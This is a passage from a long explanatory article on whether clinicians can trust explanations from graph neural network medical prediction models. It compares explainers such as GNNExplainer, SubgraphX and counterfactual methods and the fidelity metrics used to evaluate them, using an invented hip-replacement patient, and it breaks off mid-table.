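# Can clinicians trust explanations of medical prediction models? Faithfulness, stability and clinical validation of graph-based explanations

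## What is an explanation of a clinical prediction, and what would make it trustworthy?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes information about a patient and returns the probability of a medical event, such as death in hospital, a relapse of cancer or an operation within the next five years. Doctors have long used simple models called risk scores, which have a few weighted items. Many newer models learn from thousands of records and combine so many inputs that nobody can tell from the formula why they made a particular prediction. An explainer is a procedure meant to supply that reason. It takes a model and one prediction and returns the parts of the input that it rates as important. The result is often a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its share in the prediction.

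If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 patients given a predicted risk of 0.80 go on to have the event. Raw outputs are often not well calibrated. In *Primary care prediction of hip and knee replacement 1–5 years in advance*, Hancox, Kingsbury and colleagues (2025) trained on equal numbers of patients with and without surgery, and then had to rescale the outputs to match the lower rate of surgery among patients in general. An explanation describes how the model reached its prediction, so it can be completely accurate even when the predicted risk is wrong.

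### Why some models work on graphs

A graph is a set of nodes with edges that join some of them. It suits a patient's record better than a table or a simple sequence does, because one visit may produce several codes and the next may come two years later. Hancox, Clegg and colleagues chose graphs for this reason in *Developing the Temporal Graph Convolutional Neural Network Model to Predict Hip Replacement* (2024). Their English primary care data had up to ten codes in a single visit, and they expected events close together in time to indicate worse health than events far apart.

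In *KAT-GNN*, Lin, Kuo and colleagues (2025) built a typical patient graph, with nodes for visits and diagnoses. Edges link each diagnosis to the visits at which a doctor recorded it, and each visit to the next. They then added edges between clinically related diagnoses. Some of these came from SNOMED CT, a standard hierarchy of medical terms. Others came from the records and link diagnoses that occurred in the same visit more often than they would by chance. They also divided laboratory results into bands and made each band a node, such as "serum creatinine, very high". The model predicts death in hospital and coronary artery disease. For coronary artery disease, it gives a patient who develops the disease a higher score than one who does not about 93 times in 100.

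The modellers added the edges between related diagnoses, and these edges don't represent anything that happened to the patient. An explainer can still highlight one, and a clinician who read it as part of the patient's history would be mistaken.

In graphs of tissue slides, edges represent space instead of time. Ding, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *Combining graph neural network and Mamba to capture local and global tissue*, cut each digitised slide into tiles, made every tile a node and connected it to its eight nearest neighbours. Their model predicts how long patients with early-stage lung adenocarcinoma live without the cancer progressing. Each edge records the distance between two tiles and their pair of tumour growth patterns, such as "acinar" beside "solid". A separate classifier supplied the pattern labels, so its errors carry over into any explanation that highlights a boundary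 between patterns. Other pathology models use a finer scale. In the cell graphs described in *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (2020), nodes are single cells and edges are interactions between them.

The nodes of a medical knowledge graph are diseases, drugs, genes and other concepts, and its edges are known relations among them, so it need not contain any patients. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, trained TxGNN on such a graph, covering 17,080 diseases and 7,957 candidate drugs. The model ranks drugs for a disease, and the explanation is a chain of edges from the drug to the disease through intermediate concepts. Knowledge graphs can also be used for individual patients. Alsentzer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with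 Rare Genetic Diseases*, used one to build SHEPHERD, which suggests diagnoses.

The field is young. *Medical Applications of Graph Convolutional Networks Using Electronic Health Records* (Hoyt, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) covers the literature up to April 2024 and identifies 25 studies that applied the most common family of graph models to health records, eight of them from the last four months. The extra structure in a graph model does not always improve predictions. In the hip and knee work, Hancox and colleagues found that logistic regression, a far simpler method, beat their graph model on three of four tasks by the measure they considered best suited to uncommon outcomes.

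### From a patient graph to a prediction

An invented patient, aged 66, visits a GP three times. At the first visit, the GP records knee osteoarthritis and prescribes an anti-inflammatory drug. Eight months later, the GP records hypertension and starts a statin. A year after that, the GP prescribes an opioid for pain. A model estimates the patient's risk of a hip replacement within five years at 0.80.

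The patient graph has eight nodes, three for the visits and five for the recorded items. Five edges connect the items to their visits, and two link the visits in order. Each visit node includes the patient's age on that day.

Suppose the model is a graph neural network (GNN), which predicts from a graph by repeatedly passing information between connected nodes. (The real hip model of Hancox and colleagues slides filters along the record instead.) Every node starts with a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the node is. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, sets out the procedure, known as message passing, in these steps:

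1. **Message.** Each neighbour *u* of a node *v* sends a message, which the network computes from the two nodes' vectors and the features of the edge between them: $m_{u \to v} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_u, h_v, e_{uv})$. The third visit receives one message from the opioid node and one from the second visit.
2. **Aggregate.** The network combines all the messages that reach *v* into a single vector $m_v$, by an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum, a mean or a maximum.
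3. **Update.** It merges the result with the node's own vector to give a new one: $h_v' = \mathrm{UPDATE}(h_v, m_v)$.
4. **Readout.** After several rounds of the first three steps, the network pools the vectors of all the nodes and turns the pooled vector into a prediction, here 0.80.

After *L* rounds, a node's vector depends only on what lies within *L* steps of it. The anti-inflammatory drug is one step from the first visit, which is two steps from the third, so the drug can't affect the third visit's vector until the third round. As Bahi points out, aggregating with a mean discards the number of neighbours, while a sum keeps it, so a network that averages may miss how often something occurred.

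Message passing is also why a list of features cannot be the whole explanation. A second patient might have the same five items, but with the opioid at the first visit and the anti-inflammatory drug at the last. This patient's graph would be different, and the model might predict 0.55. A feature attribution could assign the opioid a larger share for one patient than for the other, but the predictions differ because of how the visits connect, which a list of codes does not show.

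The explanation subgraph, which consists of the nodes and edges that an explainer selects as the reason for a prediction, is also insufficient on its own. It can show that the opioid was attached to the third visit without showing whether the patient's age, stored at the same visit node, affected the prediction. GNNExplainer, an early and influential explainer, therefore returns both a subgraph and a subset of the node features, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. *Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar view by considering users. Features suit analysts of care teams, who think in terms of roles and specialties, but features alone do not let them follow how each contribution shifts as the pattern of collaboration changes.

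### Four questions about one explanation

Suppose that for the patient at 0.80 the explainer highlights the knee osteoarthritis, the anti-inflammatory drug, the opioid and the chain of visits that joins them, but leaves out the hypertension and the statin. The GP reads the picture as a history of joint pain that needs stronger and stronger drugs.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it shows what the model used. The GP's opinion has no bearing on this, because faithfulness depends on how the model made its prediction.

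Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the run, the patient data or the trained model changes in ways that should not matter. For example, if the GP had entered the second visit a day late, the explanation should still highlight the same history. Huang and colleagues measured one form of stability for TxGNN by making random changes to the knowledge graph and computing the correlation between the edges' importance scores before and after.

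An explanation is plausible to the degree that it agrees with what clinicians know or expect. Li and colleagues define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and note that such judgements can be very subjective. The pain history would probably seem plausible to clinicians, because osteoarthritis often affects more than one joint.

To show whether an explanation improves the GP's choice between surgical referral, physiotherapy and waiting, researchers have to compare clinicians who see the explanation with clinicians who see the prediction alone. They have run few such comparisons on graph-based models, and most of the evidence comes from models of images and tabular data.

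An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the model has learned to use the hypertension and the statin, because patients under regular blood pressure review saw a doctor more often and had their joint problems referred sooner. Deleting the osteoarthritis and both pain drugs from the graph then lowers the prediction only from 0.80 to 0.77, so an explanation that cites the pain history is plausible but unfaithful. This is probably the worst combination for a clinician, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

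A better explainer would highlight the hypertension and the statin. This explanation would be faithful, but the GP might well find it absurd. Similarly, one of the seven clinicians surveyed by Hancox, Wong and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data* questioned what hypertension had to do with hip replacement. The paper rightly warns that the lack of a plausible explanation does not make a model inaccurate. The GP's suspicion would still be useful, because the model in the invented case relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. The model could fail in a practice that reviews blood pressure by post.

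Stability on its own proves little. An explainer that highlighted the latest visit for every patient and every model would be perfectly stable but would reveal nothing. An explainer can also be unstable while pointing to things the model does use. If either pain drug is enough to hold the prediction near 0.80, the explainer might pick the anti-inflammatory in one run and the opioid in the next, so a GP who opens the record twice could get two different reasons.

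Even a faithful, stable and plausible explanation may not change the decision if it gives the clinician no new information. The GP wrote those prescriptions and already knows that the patient is in pain.

### Explaining the model and explaining the disease

From here on, we assume that the pain history is faithful after all and that removing the opioid node lowers the prediction from 0.80 to 0.60. This drop doesn't mean that the opioid raises the patient's risk. The GP prescribed it for pain, which also leads people to see surgeons. If the GP had withheld the drug, the record would lack the node and the prediction would be 0.60, but the joint would be no better. The explanation is correct about the model, but it reports a correlation, and the opioid plays no causal role in the disease.

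The outcome itself adds a further gap. Whether a patient has a hip replacement depends on the state of the joint, whether the patient wants the operation, whether a surgeon agrees and how long the waiting list is. A model that predicts hip replacements picks up the effects of all of these, and a faithful explanation may point to any of them.

Writers on clinical graph models usually know that a highlighted feature may not be a cause, but they can still write as if it were. Hancox and colleagues state that their methods do not consider causality and that highlighted features may be spurious or non-causal. Yet they also suggest that clinicians could use these features to guide painkiller prescribing, which would require causal knowledge that the methods don't provide. In a diagram of how graph models process records, Hoyt and colleagues list insight into "potential causal factors" as a benefit.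 A highlighted correlation can be a reasonable starting point for a causal study, and it is enough for some purposes, such as estimating how many operations a hospital should plan for. It is not enough for choosing a treatment, which depends on what would happen if the clinician intervened.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a clinician's attitude that the model will help. Reliance is how far the clinician shifts a decision towards the model's output. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows the model if, and only if, it is more likely to be right than they are.

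If the GP put the patient's risk at 0.40, then saw the model's estimate of 0.80 and settled on 0.60, the GP moved halfway toward the model. An observer can measure this reliance without asking how the GP feels about the model. Reliance can differ from trust, since a GP may praise the tool in a questionnaire but never change an estimate, or dislike it but copy its number when busy. Whether the move to 0.60 was appropriate depends on whether the GP or the model estimates risk more accurately for patients like this one, and finding that out requires known outcomes for many such patients.

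An explanation can help here if it lets the GP tell good predictions from bad ones. In the version of the case where the model relies on blood pressure review, a faithful display would give the GP a reason to stay near 0.40. The plausible but unfaithful display of worsening pain would more likely move the GP towards 0.80 and make them more confident in a prediction based on a shortcut.

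## How do graph explainers choose what to highlight?

Most graph explainers are post hoc, meaning that they explain a model after it has been trained, without changing it. Some alter the input and record how the prediction changes. Others work backwards from the prediction through the model's calculations. Explainers also use different definitions of importance, so two of them can run correctly on the same patient's data and highlight different things.

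The invented patient shows how this happens. The model still predicts 0.80, and the table gives its predictions with some of the three pain-related items missing from the record. In this version of the case, the hypertension and the statin have no effect, and the three visits always stay in the graph.

| Pain-related items left in the graph | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Anti-inflammatory | 0.20 |
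| Osteoarthritis | 0.30 |
| Opioid | 0.40 |
| Anti-inflammatory and opioid | 0.45 |
| Osteoarthritis and anti-inflammatory | 0.60 |
| Osteoarthritis and opioid | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.80 |

How much an item changes the prediction depends on what else is in the record. Adding the opioid to a record with no other pain item raises the prediction by 0.30, but adding it to a record with osteoarthritis raises it by 0.48. The opioid therefore has no single correct importance score, and each explainer needs a rule for assigning one.

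### Learned masks: GNNExplainer and PGExplainer

A mask is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each edge, that scale the messages passing along the edges. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S} \; MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S)$$

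Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant because the model is fixed, so the task is to find a small subgraph that leaves as little uncertainty as possible about the prediction. Trying every subgraph is out of the question for most graphs. The invented patient has seven edges and therefore 128 possible sets of edges, but a graph with 100 edges has more than $10^{30}$. GNNExplainer learns a mask instead:

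1. It gives every edge and every node feature a random starting value.
2. It applies the mask to the graph, runs the model and computes a loss, which grows as the probability of the original class falls.
3. It adds a size penalty, the sum of the mask values, and an entropy penalty, which is smallest when every value is close to 0 or 1.
4. It adjusts the mask to reduce the total, and repeats from step 2.
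5. It drops the edges with low values and returns the rest.

The method also works with a mask on nodes. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* prefers this version for tissue because pathologists recognise cells, whereas a distance rule creates the edges between them. A node mask also suits the invented patient. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted risk and each item kept adds a penalty of 0.1. Keeping all five recorded items gives a total of 0.22 + 0.50 = 0.72. Keeping the three pain items gives 0.22 + 0.30 = 0.52, and keeping only the osteoarthritis and the opioid gives 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45, the lowest total of any combination. The explainer leaves out the anti-inflammatory because it adds only 0.02 to the prediction when the other two are present. With a penalty of 0.01 per item, the best set is all three pain items.

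The user partly decides how large an explanation is. On their real datasets, Ying and colleagues capped the subgraph at 10 and the features at 5. On artificial graphs, which they had built to contain a known right answer, they set the cap to the size of that answer. This can't be done for a patient, because the right answer isn't known. A user can also apply a cut-off to the mask values, and *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024) treats 0.5 as the appropriate cut-off.

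If GNNExplainer masked features by setting them to zero, it would overlook important features whose values happen to be near zero, so it replaces them with values drawn from the data. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: A Taxonomic Survey* (Yuan, Yu, Gui and Ji) describes a different problem with edge masks, which is that fractional values may themselves raise or lower the prediction. For example, a mask value of 0.4 produces a graph in which a diagnosis is 40% attached to a visit, unlike any real record. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) points out that the mask also doesn't show whether an edge or feature counts for or against the prediction.

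GNNExplainer has to learn a new mask for every patient. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, avoid this with PGExplainer, which trains one small network to produce the masks for all cases. For a prediction about a whole graph, this network takes the vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ that the GNN has computed for the two ends of an edge and returns a score $\omega_{ij}$. During training, PGExplainer turns the score into a random edge weight,

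$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the same range. The user sets the temperature $\tau$, and a low temperature pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. PGExplainer then runs the GNN on the weighted graph, compares the result with the original prediction and updates the small network, using many graphs at once.

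PGExplainer is also designed to preserve the prediction with few edges. It scores each edge but not node features. Users can set a budget for the total edge weight and add a term that favours edges that share a node. After training, PGExplainer explains a new case in one pass, and Luo and colleagues report speeds up to 108 times those of GNNExplainer. However, each patient's explanation depends on the other patients in the explainer's training set, so a patient whose prediction has an unusual basis may receive the explanation typical of the group.

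### Shapley values, SHAP and SubgraphX

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In an explanation, the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The method adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the prediction, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

Two features have only two possible orders. For a patient who has osteoarthritis and took the opioid but never took the anti-inflammatory, the prediction is 0.78. The starting point, with neither the osteoarthritis nor the opioid, is 0.10.

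- If the osteoarthritis comes first, it adds 0.20 (from 0.10 to 0.30) and the opioid then adds 0.48.
- If the opioid comes first, it adds 0.30 (from 0.10 to 0.40) and the osteoarthritis then adds 0.38.

The Shapley value of the osteoarthritis is the average of 0.20 and 0.38, which is 0.29. For the opioid it is the average of 0.48 and 0.30, which is 0.39. The two shares add up to 0.68, exactly the gap between 0.10 and 0.78. For a set $P$ of players, the general formula is

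$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a total among features that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, features with identical effects get equal shares, a feature with no effect gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their shares.

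SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, applies this idea to prediction models in general and is commonly used to explain clinical models that take a table of features. It takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction for a background group of patients, and divides that difference among the features. A tabular model needs a value in every column, so SHAP usually replaces an omitted feature with values from the background group. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations to evaluate, so most versions rely on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

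The choice of background group changes the scores. An age of 66 may add a lot to the predicted risk of a hip replacement when the patient is compared with all adults, but almost nothing when the patient is compared with people in their sixties.

SHAP scores features separately, and the highest-scoring nodes of a graph may lie far apart. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which scores subgraphs instead so that the highlighted nodes are connected. It treats the subgraph as one player and the nodes around it as the other players.

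SubgraphX searches for the best subgraph by removing one node at a time from the full graph, which produces a tree of ever smaller graphs. At each step it favours branches that have scored well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Once the subgraph is within a size limit set by the user, it returns to the full graph and repeats the search, 20 times in the original experiments. It estimates each Shapley value from 100 random combinations of the surrounding nodes. To remove a node from a combination, it sets the node's features to zero but keeps its edges, because GNNs are sensitive to changes in structure.

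With a limit of three nodes, SubgraphX would return the first visit, the osteoarthritis and the anti-inflammatory for the invented patient. Together the two items add 0.50 when the opioid is absent and 0.40 when it is present, which averages to a score of 0.45. The best alternative of that size scores 0.31. The osteoarthritis and the opioid would score higher, but they belong to different visits, and connecting them takes all three visit nodes. With a limit of five nodes, SubgraphX would return that chain, which scores 0.64. The anti-inflammatory contributes least, but it appears in the smaller explanation because it is near the osteoarthritis in the graph.

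SubgraphX's search is slow. In tests by Yuan and colleagues on molecules with about 25 atoms, it took 78 seconds per explanation, compared with 16 seconds for GNNExplainer and 0.02 seconds for PGExplainer, which first needed six minutes of training. Li and colleagues conclude that SubgraphX cannot handle large graphs because its search tree grows exponentially. That would make it unusable on many graphs of tissue slides, which can contain thousands of cells.

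### Gradients and Grad-CAM

A gradient is the rate at which the model's output $\Phi$ changes when an input changes very slightly. For an edge with weight $\omega_{ij}$, it is $\partial \Phi / \partial \omega_{ij}$. Software already computes gradients to train the model, so an explainer can score every edge in a single backward pass, with no search and no random start. A related method, occlusion, deletes an edge and records how much the output changes.

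The two can give different results when the output has levelled off, which is called saturation. For example, a patient with five opioid prescriptions may have a predicted risk already close to the model's maximum. Slightly weakening any one prescription barely changes the prediction, so each gets a gradient near zero, even though the predicted risk would fall sharply if all five were removed.

Class activation mapping (CAM) and its successor Grad-CAM came from image analysis, where they produce heat maps over a picture. *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) adapted both to graphs of molecules. Grad-CAM takes the vectors $h_v$ that a layer of the GNN has computed for the nodes, and proceeds in two steps. For each position $k$ in the vectors, it averages the gradient of the output over all $n$ nodes, and it then uses these averages as weights:

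$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial h_{v,k}}, \qquad \mathrm{score}(v) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, h_{v,k}$$

Plain CAM uses the weights of the model's last layer in place of $\alpha_k$, so it works only for models that average all the nodes and then apply one final layer. *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection* (2025) used both methods on graphs of infants' skeletons. Each node in these graphs is a joint, so a high score points to a part of the body.

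Grad-CAM scores each node without any optimisation. It doesn't score edges, and the user chooses which layer to take the scores from. The choice of layer matters because each round of message passing mixes a node's vector with those of its neighbours. In the last layer, a high score for the third visit could reflect the opioid, the hypertension or something from an earlier visit. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* averages the scores over all the layers to get a smoother map. The user must also decide how many nodes to show. The same paper argues that a fixed number of important nuclei makes no sense when the number of cells varies between images, so it compares explainers at several cut-offs.

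### Attention weights

Some GNNs have built-in attention, which computes a weight for each edge and scales the neighbour's message by that weight. The weights are available as soon as the model has run, so it is tempting to read them as an explanation.

An attention weight describes only one step inside the model, and later layers may discard a message that was given a high weight. A model also usually has several layers, often with several sets of weights in each, so an edge has no single attention weight. Ying and colleagues had to average over the layers to compare attention with GNNExplainer. They add that when a GNN makes predictions for many nodes in one graph, an edge has the same weight for all of them, even if it matters for only one.

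Attention weights can't explain a model that has no attention layers. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* that a developer would have to add these layers and retrain the model, and that the new model's attention weights might not be faithful to the original model.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. On graphs, this is normally a small set of edges to delete. The explanation depends on what counts as a different prediction. Suppose the GP's software flags every patient with a risk above 0.50. The invented patient's risk is 0.60 without the opioid and 0.78 without the anti-inflammatory, so the flag stays on in both cases. Without the osteoarthritis, the risk drops to 0.45 and the flag turns off, so the counterfactual explanation is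 the osteoarthritis alone.

| Method | What it looks for | Items returned for the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, at a cost of 0.1 per item | A small set that preserves the prediction by itself | Osteoarthritis and opioid |
| SubgraphX, with at most three nodes | The connected group with the largest average contribution | Osteoarthritis and anti-inflammatory |
| Counterfactual, with a flag at 0.50 | The smallest deletion that removes the flag | Osteoarthritis |

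All three results follow correctly from the same eight predictions. A GP who saw only the counterfactual might conclude that the opioid was irrelevant, even though the risk would be 0.20 lower without it. A GP who saw only the GNNExplainer result might assume that both items were needed for the flag, but the osteoarthritis and the anti-inflammatory are enough to keep it on. A GP who sees an item labelled "important" on a screen cannot tell from the label which of these questions the software has answered.

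Bajaj and colleagues similarly note that when an explainer looks for a subgraph closely associated with the prediction, removing that subgraph does not necessarily change the prediction, because the rest of the graph may also support it. Their method, RCExplainer, tries to find a subgraph that supports the prediction and whose removal changes it. After message passing, the model represents each graph as a point in a space, which its last layers divide with flat boundaries. RCExplainer finds a region that contains many training graphs with the same predicted class and few or none with another. It then trains a network to select edges so that the selected edges alone give a point inside the region and the graph without them gives a point outside it. Since many graphs share the region, the explanation should depend less on accidental details of one record.

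### Surrogates and self-explainable models

A surrogate is a simple model trained to reproduce a complicated model's predictions, so that people can interpret the simple model instead. A local surrogate does this only for inputs that resemble the case in question. PGM-Explainer, for example, randomly alters the features of some nodes, records whether the prediction changes, discards the nodes that seem not to matter and fits a small probabilistic network to the rest. This network shows which nodes the prediction depends on and how they depend on each other, but it doesn't include edges from the original graph. GraphLime, another local surrogate, explains only node features, according to *A Taxonomic Survey*.

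In *Interpretable Graph Convolutional Networks for cardiovascular disease risk prediction*, Siachos, Athanasiou and colleagues (2026) represented 560 people with type 2 diabetes as nodes in one graph, with edges connecting people who had similar characteristics. They trained a GNN to predict cardiovascular disease within five years, which 41 of the patients developed. They then fitted RuleFit, which extracts if-then rules from decision trees and gives each rule a positive or negative weight. For one patient whom the model correctly identified as high-risk, an influential rule combined lipid-lowering treatment with an HDL cholesterol of 44.5 mg/dL or less. Siachos and colleagues chose rules over SHAP because clinical guidelines also use thresholds and conditions, and SHAP does not express interactions in that form.

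The rules accounted for 92.5% of the variation in the GNN's predictions, which Siachos and colleagues take as evidence that RuleFit is a faithful approximation. The figure shows that the two models give similar outputs, but they must reach them in at least partly different ways, because the GNN combines each patient's data with those of similar patients, whereas the rules use only the patient's own measurements. The rules therefore cannot show when a patient's predicted risk is high mainly because of the neighbours.

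Self-explainable models select what to highlight as part of making the prediction. In a typical design, a selector network scores every edge and keeps some of them, and a predictor network makes the prediction from the remaining subgraph. Developers train the two together, with a penalty on how much of the graph the selector keeps. The explanation subgraph is the predictor's actual input, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. Siachos and colleagues mention two recent designs that aim for more faithful explanations, the Graph Multilinear neT and the Tree-like Interpretable Framework.

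This guarantee has limits. If the selector only reduces the weight of edges without removing them, those edges can still influence the prediction. The selector also processes the whole graph before it chooses, so its choice can itself pass information to the predictor. During training, the selector could learn to keep the statin edge for every high-risk patient, and the predictor could learn to treat that edge as a sign of high risk. The predictor would then be using the statin edge, but the display would not show why the selector kept it. A hospital also cannot add this design to a model already in use without training and validating a new one.

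### When different methods give the same answer

The methods have different origins, but some are closely related. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) proves several connections between them for GNNs that sum the messages from each node's neighbours and choose between two classes.

They show that the sign of an edge's gradient can determine its mask value in GNNExplainer, regardless of the gradient's size. The best mask value for an edge is 1 if the output rises steadily as the edge's weight goes from 0 to 1, however small the rise, and 0 if the output falls steadily. In a GNN with a single linear layer, this holds for every edge, and GNNExplainer's objective keeps exactly the edges with positive gradients. With the size penalty, an edge that counts strongly against the prediction gets the same mask value, 0, as an edge that has no effect. A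 user can find the evidence against a prediction by running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as the target.

The second result links gradients to occlusion. If a GNN has only linear layers, the gradient for an edge within one layer equals the change in the output when that edge is deleted from that layer. The two may differ if the edge is deleted from all layers at once, or if the network is non-linear.

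Real clinical models are non-linear, so it matters how far the results extend. In a simple task with a one-layer model, the masks from GNNExplainer and from the rule "keep every edge with a positive gradient" had a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the same pattern. In a four-layer model that predicted distance from an infected node, the similarity was 0.85. The proof's condition of a steady rise or fall held for most edges when the model made predictions about single nodes, but when it classified whole graphs, almost every edge's gradient changed sign somewhere between 0 and 1. A prediction from a patient graph classifies the whole graph, so the proof offers little assurance there. He, Mishne and colleagues still found similar masks in many whole-graph models. They also note that the proofs treat edges one at a time and may miss dependencies between them. The invented patient's prediction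 relies on such a dependency, between the osteoarthritis and the opioid.

### The settings behind the picture

Even with a single method, the user's settings help to decide what appears on the screen.

| Setting | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit or penalty | How much the explanation may include | A lower cost per item brings the anti-inflammatory back into the GNNExplainer result |
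| Threshold | Which scores count as important | An edge with a mask value of 0.45 disappears at a cut-off of 0.5 |
| Baseline value | What replaces a missing item | SubgraphX uses zeros, and GNNExplainer draws feature values from the data |
| Random seed | The starting mask or the random samples | Two runs on the same patient may start from different masks |

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EiG-Search*, argue that the size of an explanation should vary from case to case. If a model's prediction depends on a certain chemical group, a molecule with two such groups needs a larger explanation than a molecule with one. Their method ranks each edge by how much the prediction changes when the edge's weight is set to zero. It then tries the top edge, the top two and so on, and keeps the set that best balances a large change in the prediction when the set is removed against a small change when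 only the set remains. For the invented patient, this rule would keep all three pain items, which differs from each of the three results above.

Lu and colleagues also show that an explanation can depend on whether the explainer selects nodes or edges. If three nodes are all connected to each other, selecting them includes all three edges, even when the model used only two. In a patient graph where the modellers added edges between related diagnoses, selecting two related diagnoses would also highlight the edge between them, whether or not it affected the prediction.

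The baseline can be the least visible of these settings. When modellers rescale a laboratory result so that its average is zero, replacing the result with zero gives the patient an average result. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, zero usually means that the patient does not have the disease. Two scores in the same explanation can therefore measure different comparisons, one with an average result and the other with the absence of a disease.

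## Does the highlighted subgraph show what the model used?

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by deleting part of the graph, running the model again and measuring how much the prediction changes. If the model relied on the highlighted subgraph, removing it should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only that subgraph should change the prediction little.

### The standard scores

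Let $f(G)$ be the predicted risk for the whole graph $G$, and let $G_S$ be the explanation subgraph. The two most common scores are

$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = f(G) - f(G \setminus G_S), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^{-} = f(G) - f(G_S).$$

Fidelity+ is the drop in the prediction after removing the subgraph, and it should be high. Fidelity− is the drop when only the subgraph remains, and it should be close to zero.

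This example uses a new version of the invented patient and a different model from the one behind the earlier table of predictions. The predicted risk is still 0.80, and the explainer selects the three edges that attach the osteoarthritis, the anti-inflammatory and the opioid to their visits. The model predicts 0.35 without these edges, so Fidelity+ is 0.45. It predicts 0.72 with only these edges, so Fidelity− is 0.08, and both scores look good.

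A third score compares all the predicted probabilities at once. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, define unfaithfulness as $1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It runs from 0, when the explanation alone reproduces the original probabilities, towards 1. The invented patient's probabilities of surgery and no surgery are 0.80 and 0.20 with the whole graph, and 0.72 and 0.28 with the explanation alone:

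$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.80 \ln\frac{0.80}{0.72} + 0.20 \ln\frac{0.20}{0.28} \approx 0.084 - 0.067 = 0.017$$

The unfaithfulness is then $1 - e^{-0.017}$, or about 0.017.

Other studies use "unfaithfulness" for a different formula. *Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2021) averages the straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities over the case and slightly altered copies of it. For the invented patient alone, without altered copies, this distance is 0.11, more than six times the figure from the other formula, although the predictions are the same. Unfaithfulness scores can therefore be compared only within a study.

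### A drop needs something to compare it with

Suppose three of the patient's seven edges are now deleted at random, and the risk falls to 0.40. The random edges have a Fidelity+ of 0.40, only 0.05 below the explanation's 0.45, so deleting random edges produces most of the same drop. Some studies count only whether the predicted class changes, which hides even this small difference. The GP's flag is set at 0.50, so both deletions remove it and both get a perfect score.

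One random draw is not enough for a fair comparison. Of the 35 ways to choose three edges from seven, 31 include at least one edge from the explanation. On a graph this small, a random choice will often include an important edge, so an evaluator should draw many random subgraphs and report the spread as well as the average.

The random subgraphs also have to be the same size as the explanation, because a subgraph can score well just by being large. The whole graph, for example, would have a Fidelity− of exactly zero, and removing it would leave the model with no input. It would therefore get the best possible score without showing the GP which parts of the graph the model used.

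### Why deletion can mislead

Even a large gap between the effects of deleting the explanation and deleting random edges may not mean much, because the model was never trained on incomplete graphs. After the deletion, the invented patient's first and third visits have no recorded items. If every visit in the training data had at least one code, this input is out of distribution, and the prediction of 0.35 might reflect the missing pain history or an arbitrary response to empty visits. Fidelity− has a similar problem, because keeping only the three edges cuts the links between visits and leaves the model with three unconnected fragments.

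This problem can be severe for molecules. MUTAG is a widely used collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause genetic mutations, and chemists regard a nitro group (NO₂) as one of the causes. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this group has only two edges, while the model learned from whole molecules. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) plotted the vectors that a GNN computed for such fragments. The fragments that make a molecule toxic lay closer to the non-toxic molecules than to the toxic ones, so the model classified them as non-toxic.

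The standard scores can then rank a wrong explanation above the right one. Zheng and colleagues scored two explanations of the model's prediction for a MUTAG molecule: the chemical group known to cause mutations, and an adversarial subgraph that contained nothing relevant to the label.

| Explanation | Fidelity+ (should be high) | Fidelity− (should be near zero) | Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|
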